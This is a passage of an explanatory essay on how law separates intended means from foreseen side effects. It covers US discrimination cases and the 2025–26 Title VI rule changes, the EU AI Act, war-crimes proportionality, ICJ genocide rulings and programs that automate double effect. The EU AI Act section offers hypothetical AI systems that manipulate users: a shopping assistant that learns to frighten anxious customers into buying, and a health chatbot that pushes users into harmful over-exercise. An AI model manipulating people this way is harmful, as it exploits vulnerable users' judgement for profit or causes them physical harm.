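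She relied on the presumption that people intend the natural and foreseeable consequences of their acts, which had ended in English murder law in 1967. A judge in the lower court agreed with her. He accepted that the legislature had not wished to harm women, but thought the harm followed as inevitably as "if tails is up, heads must be down".

In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 7–2 to reject the argument that a preference for veterans was intended to discriminate against women. Justice Potter Stewart conceded that the legislature must have known that most veterans were men. But he wrote that a discriminatory purpose means that the legislature chose the law at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its effects on a group. The preference would have helped veterans just as much if half of them had been women, so the exclusion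 of women was a side effect. Under the virtual certainty test for murder, a jury could have found that the legislature intended that exclusion.

The comparison with a coin fits the harm to non-veterans better than the harm to women. Moving veterans up a list moves everyone else down, so the harm to non-veterans was part of the means. The list hurt women more than men only because more men than women had served in the armed forces, and the legislature gained nothing from the extra harm to women.

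Stewart still treated foresight as evidence of purpose, saying in a footnote that such an inevitable effect supports "a strong inference" that the legislature wanted it. The inference failed here because the law had a legitimate purpose and its history was evidence against it. Massachusetts had first adopted the preference to help ageing veterans of the Civil War, and had repeatedly included women who served. Justice John Paul Stevens also gave weight to the number of men the law disadvantaged, 1,867,000, compared with 2,954,000 women.

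Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented with Justice William Brennan, thought a legislature could want both to help veterans and to disadvantage women. He preferred to compare rates, and 47% of the state's adult men were veterans but only 0.8% of its adult women. Most states gave veterans only a few extra points, so Massachusetts could have helped them while disadvantaging women less. Until 1971 the law had also exempted jobs "especially calling for women", which in practice were low-grade clerical and secretarial posts. Marshall argued that when a foreseeable effect is this lopsided, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in its choice.

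The exemption is good evidence that legislators had thought about women's jobs, but weaker evidence that they wanted to keep women out of other jobs. Marshall's proposal about the burden of proof is more persuasive, because a legislature has its own records and can explain why it rejected milder schemes, whereas Feeney had to prove what hundreds of people had wanted over eight decades. *Intent & Equal Protection* (1983) argued that the decision had made the intent standard virtually useless as a test of race and sex discrimination.

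### Using race or sex as a means

The purpose test is narrow, but it covers the means a law uses as well as its final goal. Stewart wrote in the same opinion that a racial classification is presumptively invalid "regardless of purported motivation". If Massachusetts had given preference to all men as a cheap way to reach most veterans, its goal would still have been to help veterans, but a court would have treated the law as intentional discrimination because it used sex as its means.

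The Supreme Court ruled against a battery manufacturer in *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991). The company had barred women from jobs that exposed them to lead unless they could prove that they were infertile, because lead can harm a fetus. The plaintiffs did not have to show that the company disliked women. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the absence of a malevolent motive does not turn an openly discriminatory policy into a neutral one. A rule that judged only final goals would have cleared the company, since its stated goal was to protect children.

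The same reasoning applies when the goal is to help a disadvantaged group. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court struck down admissions policies that considered applicants' race to create diverse classes. The universities did not want to harm the applicants they turned away, but they used race to choose between applicants.

An intentional classification can still be lawful. Under the Constitution, a government may classify people by sex if doing so is closely related to an important objective, and by race only with an extraordinary justification.

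### The federal rules of 2025 and 2026

Title VI, another part of the Civil Rights Act, bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Supreme Court said in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that the statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. But since 1964, federal agencies had issued regulations under it that also prohibited discriminatory effects. *Sandoval* stopped private individuals from suing under those regulations but left the agencies free to enforce them.

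On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of ending disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give such cases low priority and the Attorney General to start repealing the Title VI regulations. The Department of Justice (2025) changed its regulations in December. The Commerce Department followed with a rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), that took effect in April. The Department of Transportation followed in June, and the education and health departments in July.

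| Department | Effective date | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 10 December 2025 | The ban on criteria that have discriminatory effects; the words "or effect" in the rule on where to put facilities; provisions on affirmative action; a rule on employment practices that tend to discriminate |
| Transportation | 11 June 2026 | Much the same provisions, including a ban on criteria that substantially impair a programme's objectives for one racial group |
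| Education | 24 July 2026 | Its disparate-impact provisions, which it had used in cases about school discipline |
| Health and Human Services | 24 July 2026 | The ban on criteria with discriminatory effects; a duty to overcome the effects of past discrimination; permission to consider race in order to reach groups that a programme served badly |

Title VI still bans intentional discrimination, because only Congress can repeal that ban. Title VII still contains the effect test that Congress added in 1991. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act still recognises disparate impact. State civil rights laws and federal duties to keep data also continue, according to Mitropoulos and Hildonen's *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026).

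An effect test may remain in a statute but go unenforced. *Trump Admin Strikes Against DEI on 'Disparate Impact'* (O'Neil, 2026) describes an effort to remove disparate-impact theory from the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII. Employees can still bring their own Title VII cases. Courts have also restricted the effect test. *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a judge permanently barred the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing certain effect rules against Louisiana entities.

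The departments still consider outcomes. The Justice Department kept a regulation under which recipients of its funding should have racial and ethnic data on who benefits from their programmes, and it says such data can help prove intentional discrimination. The health department also says it will consider statistical disparities along with other evidence. This follows *Arlington Heights*, where an unequal effect was a starting point for an inquiry into purpose. If a hospital turns away far more Black patients than white ones, an investigator may still ask why, but can no longer win a Title VI case by showing that the hospital has no good reason for the policy that causes the difference.

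### The arguments over the change

The Justice Department argues that an agency may not forbid by regulation what the statute permits. It also argues that, in practice, the effect test makes people discriminate, because an organisation that fears liability for unequal results will count people by race and adjust its decisions until the numbers look right. On this view, a rule meant to prevent a harmful side effect gives organisations a reason to use race as a means. The U.S. Department of Education makes the same complaint about the treatment of schools. It says officials found schools at fault solely because they disciplined more minority students, even though the schools applied neutral discipline policies evenly.

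Critics reply that intentional discrimination is much harder to prove. In *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*, Walsh and Sawchuk (2026) report that Catherine Lhamon, who ran the department's civil rights office under Presidents Obama and Biden, expects enforcement to suffer in areas such as access to advanced courses. Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund told them that the regulations had influenced schools even when they weren't enforced, because schools wrote their policies with the rules in mind. Sixty organisations demanded action in *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026). Critics also object that the department skipped the usual period for public comment, relying on an exception for rules about grants and benefits.

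Both sides therefore think the effect test changed how organisations behaved, but they disagree about how. There is little evidence to settle this. The Justice Department counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews connected with its grants for the financial years 2020 to 2024, but it does not record which concerned only unequal effects. It describes its enforcement since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic".

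The worry about racial balancing is strongest when a practice is useful but expensive to prove useful, because an employer might then prefer to adjust the results rather than pay for a study. The worry is weaker in a case like *Griggs*, where Duke Power could have complied without considering anyone's race by dropping a diploma requirement it did not need. The Education Department also overstates its case when it says demographic data alone could establish a violation. Lhamon told Walsh and Sawchuk that the Obama administration investigated some districts and found no unjustified effect.

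The Justice Department considered the argument that the effect test uncovers hidden intentional discrimination, but said that other considerations outweigh this benefit and that investigators can still use data on disparities. After *Feeney*, though, even an overwhelming and predictable disparity may not prove purpose if the policy has a legitimate explanation. The data will help most against organisations that have also left other evidence, such as a revealing email or a sudden change of procedure.

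### Manipulative AI systems in European law

The European Union faced the same choice when it drafted its AI Act. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to ban AI systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour" in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The distortion had to be the purpose, but the harm did not. A company that manipulated people to make money would have met the purpose requirement even if it regretted any injuries, because it used the distortion as a means to profit.

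A company could have escaped liability more easily by denying that it meant to distort anything. For example, the developers of a shopping assistant may train it to increase sales without telling it how. If it learns to frighten anxious customers into buying, the developers can truthfully say that they aimed only to increase sales. Because nobody planned the manipulation, an investigator who reads their emails may find no evidence of a plan.

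A recital, an explanatory passage in the preamble, narrowed the draft further by saying that intention may not be presumed if the distortion comes from factors outside the system that its provider or user cannot control. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that this seemed to exclude harm arising from a system's interaction with its users. On a social platform, for instance, it can be hard to separate the algorithm's effects from what users do to one another.

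The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both proposed to extend the ban to effects. Article 5(1)(a) of the final Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. According to a new recital, the provider need not have intended to cause significant harm. European consumer law already had a similar rule in the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which lets authorities stop a practice without proving the trader's intent.

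The word "purposefully" could have made the ban depend on the provider's intent again. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 avoid this by considering the technique as well as the people who built the system. Under them, the ban may cover a system that learned to manipulate from examples in its training data, or because people rated it higher during training when it manipulated them. One example is a chatbot that its provider designed to encourage healthy habits. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into excessive exercise without rest or water, and some users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, even though the provider did not intend this.

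The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The final recital keeps an exception for outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control, so the result is close to a foreseeability rule. The American objection about racial balancing has no obvious counterpart here, because a company can comply by making its system less manipulative, which nothing in the Act forbids.

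Investigators no longer have to prove the company's purpose, but they must prove the system's effect on people. If a lonely user spends his savings on a companion app, they must show that the app's techniques impaired his judgement and that he would not have spent the money anyway. This may be as hard as proving purpose, although the company's experiments on its users could provide good evidence.

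## War crimes and genocide: inferring purpose from a pattern of attacks

The law of war, like the law on discrimination, has one rule about purpose and another about effects, and both protect civilians. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids armed forces to target civilians, however much the attack would help them win. If they attack a military target and expect civilians to die as well, the Protocol forbids the attack only when the expected harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call this second rule proportionality. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both accept proportionality as part of customary law.

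The final goal hardly matters under either rule, since an army fighting a just war must respect the same limits as the aggressor. The first rule resembles the intention rule, so it prohibits the terror bomber from killing children to frighten their government. The tactical bomber has to satisfy the second, which resembles the foreseeability rule but also requires weighing the expected harm against the military advantage. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked in 2003 whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties. The statute of the International Criminal Court is narrower, making a disproportionate attack a crime only if the attacker knows that the harm will be clearly excessive.

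The Protocol also forbids violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among civilians. Hardly any commander wants terror for its own sake, so this ban would be almost useless if "purpose" meant the final goal. The tribunal convicted Galić under this ban for a campaign of sniping and shelling, and the appeal judges said that terror need not have been his only purpose. The trial judges had also said that if an attack looks disproportionate, a court may infer that civilians were the real target, so evidence about effects can become evidence about purpose.

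### Estimating deaths before a strike

American planners assess the risk to civilians with a method that the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a 2009 instruction, now public. They confirm the target and draw a radius around it, based on how far the weapon's blast and fragments reach. If no civilian buildings lie inside the radius, they end the assessment. Otherwise they look for a smaller bomb, a different fuse or a different angle of attack, and then allow for how well the nearby buildings would withstand the blast. They estimate the number of casualties only if civilian buildings are still at risk after these steps.

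Planners estimate casualties by multiplying the affected area by the number of people likely to be there per square metre and by the share of them the weapon would kill or injure. Suppose a bomb affects 2,000 square metres of housing, with five people sleeping in every 1,000 square metres, and would hurt 40% of them. The planners would expect 2 × 5 × 0.4, or four casualties. If most residents go out to work, a daytime strike might halve that number.

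The method leaves out people walking or driving past. It also assumes that planners have identified the target correctly, which isn't always true. In 2021 Azmat Khan of The New York Times examined military files on more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, mostly from the air war in Iraq and Syria. At the places she visited, misidentified targets accounted for 17% of the incidents but nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

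Armed forces also set thresholds for expected civilian deaths above which an officer needs a superior's approval, though few of these are public. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they asked more than 50 times and that he approved every request. In 2016 USA Today reported that limits in the campaign against Islamic State ranged from zero to ten civilian deaths, depending on the place and the target. President Obama's 2013 policy for strikes away from active battlefields was stricter and required near certainty that no civilian would be killed or injured.

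Patrick Kingsley and colleagues reported in The New York Times in December 2024 that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could often strike only if they expected no civilian harm, and they could rarely risk ten or more deaths. The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules but said its forces still complied with the law. According to the same article, officers often estimated how many people were in a building from phone use in the surrounding area.

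A threshold for expected civilian deaths determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. Four expected deaths may be excessive if the target is a single sentry, while forty may not be if it is the headquarters directing an offensive. Comparing civilian deaths directly with military advantage would require deciding how many lives a headquarters is worth, and no treaty sets a number. Even when the advantage is saving other lives, the law doesn't specify how many enemy civilians a commander may expect to kill to save one of his own soldiers.

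A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would weigh military advantage against civilian harm in the same way. It suggested asking what a "reasonable military commander" would decide. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman and colleagues asked experts to judge hypothetical strikes and found that their answers varied widely. The rule can still condemn extreme cases, such as flattening an apartment block to kill one sentry. In less extreme cases, both a well-meaning commander and a court reviewing the attack afterwards may be unsure whether it is lawful.

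### The shells that fell on Knin

In August 1995 the Croatian army retook the Krajina, a region that rebel Serbs had controlled since 1991. The offensive, Operation Storm, included artillery fire on Knin and three smaller towns, and most of the region's Serbs fled. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal charged General Ante Gotovina, one of the commanders, with crimes that included unlawful attacks on civilians. All four towns contained military targets, so the judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at those targets or at the towns themselves.

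Gotovina's written order told his artillery to put the towns under fire, which could mean the whole of each town or only the targets inside it. The trial judges therefore looked at where the shells had landed. They reasoned that a shell that landed within 200 metres of a legitimate target had probably been aimed at it, and that one that landed farther away had not. Too many shells had landed farther away for the judges to attribute them all to error. In 2011 they concluded that the army had treated the towns themselves as targets, and sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

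All five appeal judges agreed that the trial judges had never explained where the 200 metres came from. No witness had proposed that figure, and the trial judges had applied it to all four towns even though the guns stood at different distances from them and artillery becomes less accurate with distance. Wind and temperature also affect accuracy.

A simple calculation shows how much the margin matters. If shells scatter equally in all directions around a target, following a normal distribution, the share that lands more than 200 metres away is 2 to the power of −(200/*m*)², where *m* is the median miss in metres. About 3 shells in 1,000 would land that far away if the median miss were 70 metres, about 60 if it were 100 metres, and about 290 if it were 150 metres. Fifty craters beyond 200 metres would be strong evidence of unlawful fire if the median miss were 70 metres, but roughly what lawful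 fire produces if it were 100. Real guns scatter more along the line of fire than across it, and one mistake in aiming can displace a whole salvo, so a court would need figures from an expert rather than from this formula.

In 2012 the appeal judges held, by three to two, that without the 200-metre standard the craters could not prove the attacks unlawful. Some of the distant shells might have been aimed at military vehicles moving through the towns. The majority also held that the order by itself was not enough to prove the attacks unlawful. The trial judges had relied heavily on the shelling to find a criminal plan to remove the Serbs, so the majority rejected that finding too and acquitted Gotovina and his co-defendant, Mladen Markač.

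Judge Carmel Agius, dissenting, thought the majority had made the whole case depend on the 200 metres instead of considering the order, the craters and the other evidence together. Judge Fausto Pocar wrote that the judgment "contradicts any sense of justice". The dissenters had a point about method, because several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case. But the craters were the main evidence of how the gunners had understood an ambiguous order, and it is hard to say how much the craters strengthened the case without knowing how widely lawful fire would have scattered.

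The trial judges had also applied the proportionality rule to one target, the apartment of the Krajina Serb leader Milan Martić. They accepted that he was a legitimate target but found the attack disproportionate, because the army had fired twelve shells at the building from about 25 kilometres away, with only a slight chance of hitting him and a serious risk to his neighbours. The majority on appeal objected that the trial judges had not properly assessed how much advantage his death would have brought, and had made no findings about the resulting casualties or damage. The first objection is fair, though it is not obvious how they should have assessed the advantage. The second is weaker, because proportionality depends on what an attacker could expect beforehand, not on the harm that resulted.

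### Intent to destroy a group

Green's *Genocide, in all the circumstances* explains that the 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as any of five acts, such as killing members of a group or causing them serious bodily or mental harm, committed with intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The Convention adds the words "as such", so the perpetrator must be aiming at the group and not only at individuals who belong to it. A soldier who massacres a village to steal its cattle commits murder, and probably a war crime, but not necessarily genocide.

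The motive for destroying a group does not affect whether the crime is genocide. In the case of Goran Jelisić, a camp guard, the Yugoslavia tribunal said in 2001 that a person may commit genocide for money, political advantage or power. If a government exterminates a people to take their land, the land is the final goal and the extermination is a means to it. A rule that covered only final goals would therefore not count this as genocide.

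It is less settled whether destroying a group as a side effect can count as genocide. Imagine a general who starves a province to defeat a rebellion, knowing that the minority living there will die out. His plan requires the defeat of the rebels, but not the death of the minority. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, says that debates about proof often fail to separate whether intent means purpose or knowledge from how certain a court must be and when it may infer intent from conduct. The international criminal tribunals have generally required purpose. According to Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (2026), the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has adopted their interpretation. Myanmar urged the Court to use the tribunals' case law with discernment rather than automatically. This argument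 has some merit, because a criminal court judges one defendant's intent, whereas a state acts through thousands of people who may want different things.

Governments seldom write down a plan to destroy a people, so courts mostly infer the intent from a pattern of conduct. The International Court of Justice accepts this inference only if no other could reasonably be drawn. The claim fails if the evidence also fits an innocent explanation, or one that is criminal but not genocidal. The test resembles the criminal rule that applied to Gotovina.

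### Bosnia and Croatia

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Court accepted that Bosnian Serb forces had killed and abused Muslims on a huge scale across Bosnia. But for most of the country, it was not convinced that they meant to destroy the group. They might have meant to clear territory for a Serb state, and the Court held that "ethnic cleansing" of this kind is not in itself genocide.

The Court made an exception for Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. Neither expulsion nor military need explains these killings well. The forces bused out the women and younger children, and could have expelled the men they had captured too. Instead they executed them over several days, without separating soldiers from civilians. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) notes that the Court held Serbia responsible only for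 failing to prevent and punish the genocide, not for the killings.

*Croatia v. Serbia* (2015) concerned the war that ended with Operation Storm. Croatia said that Serb forces had committed genocide in 1991 and afterwards, and Serbia counterclaimed over Storm itself. The Court found that Serb forces had killed and seriously harmed many Croats, but thought their main aim was to make the Croats leave. It also thought the number of deaths was small for a campaign of destruction. Even if 12,500 people had died, as Croatia alleged, that was about 0.7% of the 1.7 to 1.8 million Croats living in the affected regions.

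On the counterclaim, the Court had conflicting trial and appeal judgments in *Gotovina* about the same shelling. It gave more weight to the appeal judgment and did not find that the Croatian army had deliberately shelled civilians. It also read the minutes of a meeting on the island of Brioni, where President Franjo Tuđman and his generals had planned the offensive. It thought the minutes suggested, at most, that the men wanted the Serbs to leave. The Court therefore rejected the claims of both states.

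| Case | Killings | Main rival explanation | Did the Court infer genocidal intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) | Over 7,000 at Srebrenica and many more elsewhere | Clearing territory for a Serb state | Only at Srebrenica, and it did not attribute the killings there to Serbia |
| *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015) | Croatia alleged 12,500 | Forcing Croats to leave; for Storm, forcing Serbs to leave | No |
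| *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) | At least 10,000 | Counter-insurgency, displacement or collective punishment | Yes, by nine votes to six |

### The inference about Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. In August 2017, after an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked police and army posts, the military began what it called clearance operations there. The Gambia brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in 2019 (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, 2026). The Court gave its judgment on 19 November 2026. According to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026), it was the first time the Court had condemned a state for genocide.

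In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice examined events in three villages at length, and others more briefly, before considering what the operations had in common. Much of the evidence came from two United Nations bodies. International lawyer Marko Milanovic explains in the second part of *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court was somewhat cautious about one of them, a fact-finding mission, because the mission had needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" what it reported. The Court gave considerable weight to the reports of the other body, which had collected evidence to the standard of a criminal trial.

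According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment, the Court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. It also found that more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2017 and that about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed. The Court found that three of the four kinds of genocidal act The Gambia alleged had taken place, but that the evidence for the other was not conclusive.

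It then considered four groups of facts in deciding whether the army had intended to destroy the group. deHahn (2026), in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*, summarises them:

- Myanmar had discriminated against the Rohingya by law for years, and hate speech portrayed them as subhuman and as a violent threat. The army had mounted earlier operations against them.
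- The army singled out Rohingya villages and left non-Rohingya areas in the same places untouched. The authorities later razed Rohingya villages and organised the settlement of other communities on the land.
- Soldiers committed sexual violence that degraded the victims and their communities, and they attacked children. The Court found the attacks on children hard to explain except by the children's membership of the group.
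- The operations were systematic and on a very large scale.

Several of these facts would be weak evidence on their own. Armies often attack one community's villages and not another's because they expect to find the enemy there. Discriminatory laws and hate speech show hostility, but one would also expect hostility before an expulsion. The attacks on children are stronger evidence, as are the killings of people who were already running away, which Green emphasises. The Court found that security forces had "systematically shot at Rohingya as they were fleeing".

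### Counter-insurgency and expulsion

Myanmar denied genocide and said its forces had been fighting terrorists. The Court accepted that the armed group had attacked government posts but, according to the guide, found many features of Myanmar's response "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". This seems right, because a real attack gives an army a reason to search for the attackers, but not to kill infants or settle other people on the burnt land. The Court did not have to decide whether Myanmar also wanted to defeat the insurgents, because that aim does not account for what the soldiers did.

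Expulsion is a much better rival explanation. It accounts for the burning, the razing and the resettlement, and the Rohingya did leave. Green thinks even a policy of ethnic cleansing would not explain the shooting of people in flight or the systematic replacement of their villages. He is more persuasive about the shooting than about the villages, since anyone who wanted the Rohingya gone for good would have had reason to build over their homes. But the shooting and the rapes could also have been meant to terrify the survivors into staying away.

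The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain the violations, so destruction was not the only purpose one could infer.

The test requires genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference, but Klamberg (2026) points out in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that all the judges agreed a state can have other intents as well. A state can want to expel some members of a group and destroy others, so proof that it wanted to expel people is not a defence.

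The clarification is of limited help because a court must still rule out the explanation that the army wanted only to expel the group. It can't do that by observing that the army may have wanted both to expel and to destroy the group. It has to find acts that an aim of expulsion alone doesn't explain, such as the executions of captured men at Srebrenica. For Myanmar, the best candidates are the killing of small children and the shooting of people who were already leaving, but the judges disagreed over whether these were enough. Klamberg concludes that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent.

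Like the terror bomber, soldiers who kill thousands of people to make hundreds of thousands leave intend those deaths as a means. It is less clear whether they also intend to destroy part of the group. One could argue that they do, because killing a large number of its members is the same thing as destroying part of it, or that they don't, because they needed only enough deaths to cause panic and would have been satisfied with fewer. The Convention doesn't solve this version of the closeness problem, though courts reduce it by requiring that the perpetrator intend to destroy a substantial part of the group.

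### Whether the Court changed the test

The formal test has not changed. Milanovic notes that the Court again required "fully conclusive" evidence, although Judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited it to reconsider. He regards that standard as practically indistinguishable from proof beyond reasonable doubt. He sees only one clear break with earlier cases, which concerned the duty to prevent genocide.

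But Milanovic also finds the Court's assessment of the evidence "substantially more flexible than it was in the past". The joint dissent made the same complaint more sharply, accusing the majority of following the earlier cases in form while undermining them in practice. He thinks this is partly true as a description. He still considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole, though he does not say he would have decided the case the same way.

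The numbers give some support to the charge of flexibility. According to deHahn, the Court found that the security forces had killed 1.2% of Myanmar's Rohingya. In 2015 it had treated a share of about 0.7% in Croatia as a reason to doubt genocidal intent. The figure for Myanmar is larger, but not by enough to explain opposite conclusions. The comparison is rough, because the Court measured the Croatian deaths against the population of particular regions, and 10,000 was a minimum for the Rohingya deaths. The nature of the killings also counts. The share who died is only evidence of what the killers wanted, and a massacre can fall far short of its aim because most of the intended victims escape.

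Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, object that the Court's approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and they doubt that this will strengthen the Convention. Killing, rape and burning usually accompany mass expulsions, so a court that infers an intent to destroy from those acts too readily will find genocide in most mass expulsions. Martin reports the opposite complaint, that the strict test makes genocide nearly impossible to prove. If expulsion is always a reasonable explanation for such acts, a government that both expels and exterminates will be hard to hold responsible for genocide, because it can point to the expulsion as its defence.

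Shortly before the judgment, Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned the Court not to lower the threshold for genocide, arguing that others could use a weaker standard against the United States and its allies. Afterwards, Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", as AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports.

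The Court was also divided on the other claims, but most of those votes were less close. By eleven votes to four it held that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible, and by fourteen to one that it had not passed the laws the Convention requires. It also held by fourteen to one that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. The vote on the duty to prevent genocide was again nine to six.

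### Lawful attacks and genocidal intent

Most of the Rohingya victims were already in the army's power when soldiers killed them, so the rules on targeting were largely irrelevant to their deaths. In other wars, bombing and shelling cause most civilian deaths, and the attacker will say that each strike was proportionate. Israel has answered South Africa's claim of genocide in Gaza partly by saying that it complies with the law of war. The Court has yet to decide the claim.

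Lizaveta Tarasevich's *Awful but Lawful* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) traces the Court's position. In 2015 the Court said that an act can be lawful under the law of war and still breach another international obligation. Croatia had suggested 17 signs of genocidal intent, and the Court treated one of them, the claim that casualties went "far in excess of what was justified by military necessity", as among the most important. In the Myanmar case, as Milanovic explains, the Court confirmed that a killing need not violate the law of war to count as an act of genocide. Compliance with that law can still be relevant to the attacker's intent.

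That division makes sense, because proportionality depends on how the harm compares with the military advantage, not on what the attacker secretly hoped for. A commander who wanted to destroy a people could choose only strikes that pass the test and still welcome every incidental death. But those strikes would be poor evidence of his intent, because the military advantage is enough to explain each of them. To prove genocide, a court would have to look elsewhere, perhaps at his orders, how he treated prisoners, or whether he let food through.

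## Computer programs that apply ethical rules to means and side effects

Programmers who automate the doctrine of double effect enter the goal themselves, whereas a court has to infer an army's goal from its orders and from whom it shot. Few programmers have tried this. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing and listed only three applied frameworks for double effect. The programs handle only simple cases, but they test the doctrine well because programmers must make precise any definition of "means" that philosophers have left vague.

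### What the programmer has to supply

Before a program can classify a death as a means or a side effect, somebody has to give it the available actions, the causal links between events, a value for each outcome and the agent's goal. In the switch case, the actions are pulling the lever and doing nothing. The causal links are that the lever determines which track the trolley takes and that the trolley kills whoever is on that track. The values might be −5 if the five die and −1 if the one dies, and the goal is that the five survive.

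Most of these programs identify means by rerunning the events with something removed. If the agent no longer reaches the goal, the program classifies the removed item as a means. Otherwise, it classifies the item as a side effect. The programs differ in what they remove, and that choice can reverse the verdict.

### Removing the victim

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a formal logic with symbols for what an agent believes, intends and ought to do. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then checks whether an act meets the doctrine's conditions. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley threatens two people instead of five. Each death counts as −1, and the net value of the act must exceed 0.5.

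| Condition | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| The act is not forbidden | Passes | Passes |
| The good effects outweigh the bad by more than a set amount | Passes, because one person dies instead of two | Passes, because one person dies instead of two |
| The agent intends at least one good effect | Passes, because the agent intends to save the two | Passes, because the agent intends to save the two |
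| The agent intends no bad effect | Passes | Passes |
| No bad effect is a means to a good one | Passes | Fails |

They also state that the agent should prefer not to be in the situation. They left this condition out of the program because it requires hard reasoning about what the agent would have wanted in different circumstances.

To test whether a man's death is a means of saving the other two, the program deletes every statement that mentions the man and checks whether the two still survive. In the switch case they do, because the trolley still turns onto the side track, which is now empty, so the man's death is not a means. In the footbridge case nothing is left to stop the trolley, so the two die and the man's death counts as a means.

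Each case took fewer than 40 formulas to describe. The means test ran in about half a second for the switch and a twentieth of a second for the footbridge.

Oddly, pushing the man passes the condition on intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave the agent an obligation to save the two people, and the program derived the agent's intention from that obligation. Nothing in the description implied an intention to kill, so the prover found none. The program also treats a bad effect as unintended unless it can prove otherwise, so missing information makes the agent more likely to pass the condition.

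Under Boyle's strict reading of intention, the pusher could say that he needed the man's bulk and not his death. Removing the whole man, and not only his death, rules out this excuse because his bulk disappears too. This test is close to Quinn's idea of direct agency, which depends on whether the agent makes use of the victim. It would also count the death in Thomson's loop case as a means. In a craniotomy, it would probably not count the fetus's death as a means, because without the fetus the woman would be in no danger.

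The test fails when the same person receives the benefit and suffers the harm. Suppose a painkiller makes a patient drowsy and then relieves her pain. If the program deletes every statement about the patient, it also removes the relief, so it would classify the drowsiness as a means to the relief. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord noticed a similar problem with a bat that breaks a window, and called their definition "far from perfect". The fault is serious for a program that applies the doctrine of double effect, because pain relief for the dying is one of the doctrine's standard examples.

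### A man who would have drowned anyway

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", a software library that checks an act against several ethical rules. The user describes a case using true-or-false variables and equations that link them. One event counts as a cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To test whether a harm is a means, HERA switches off only that harmful fact and leaves the rest of the description in place.

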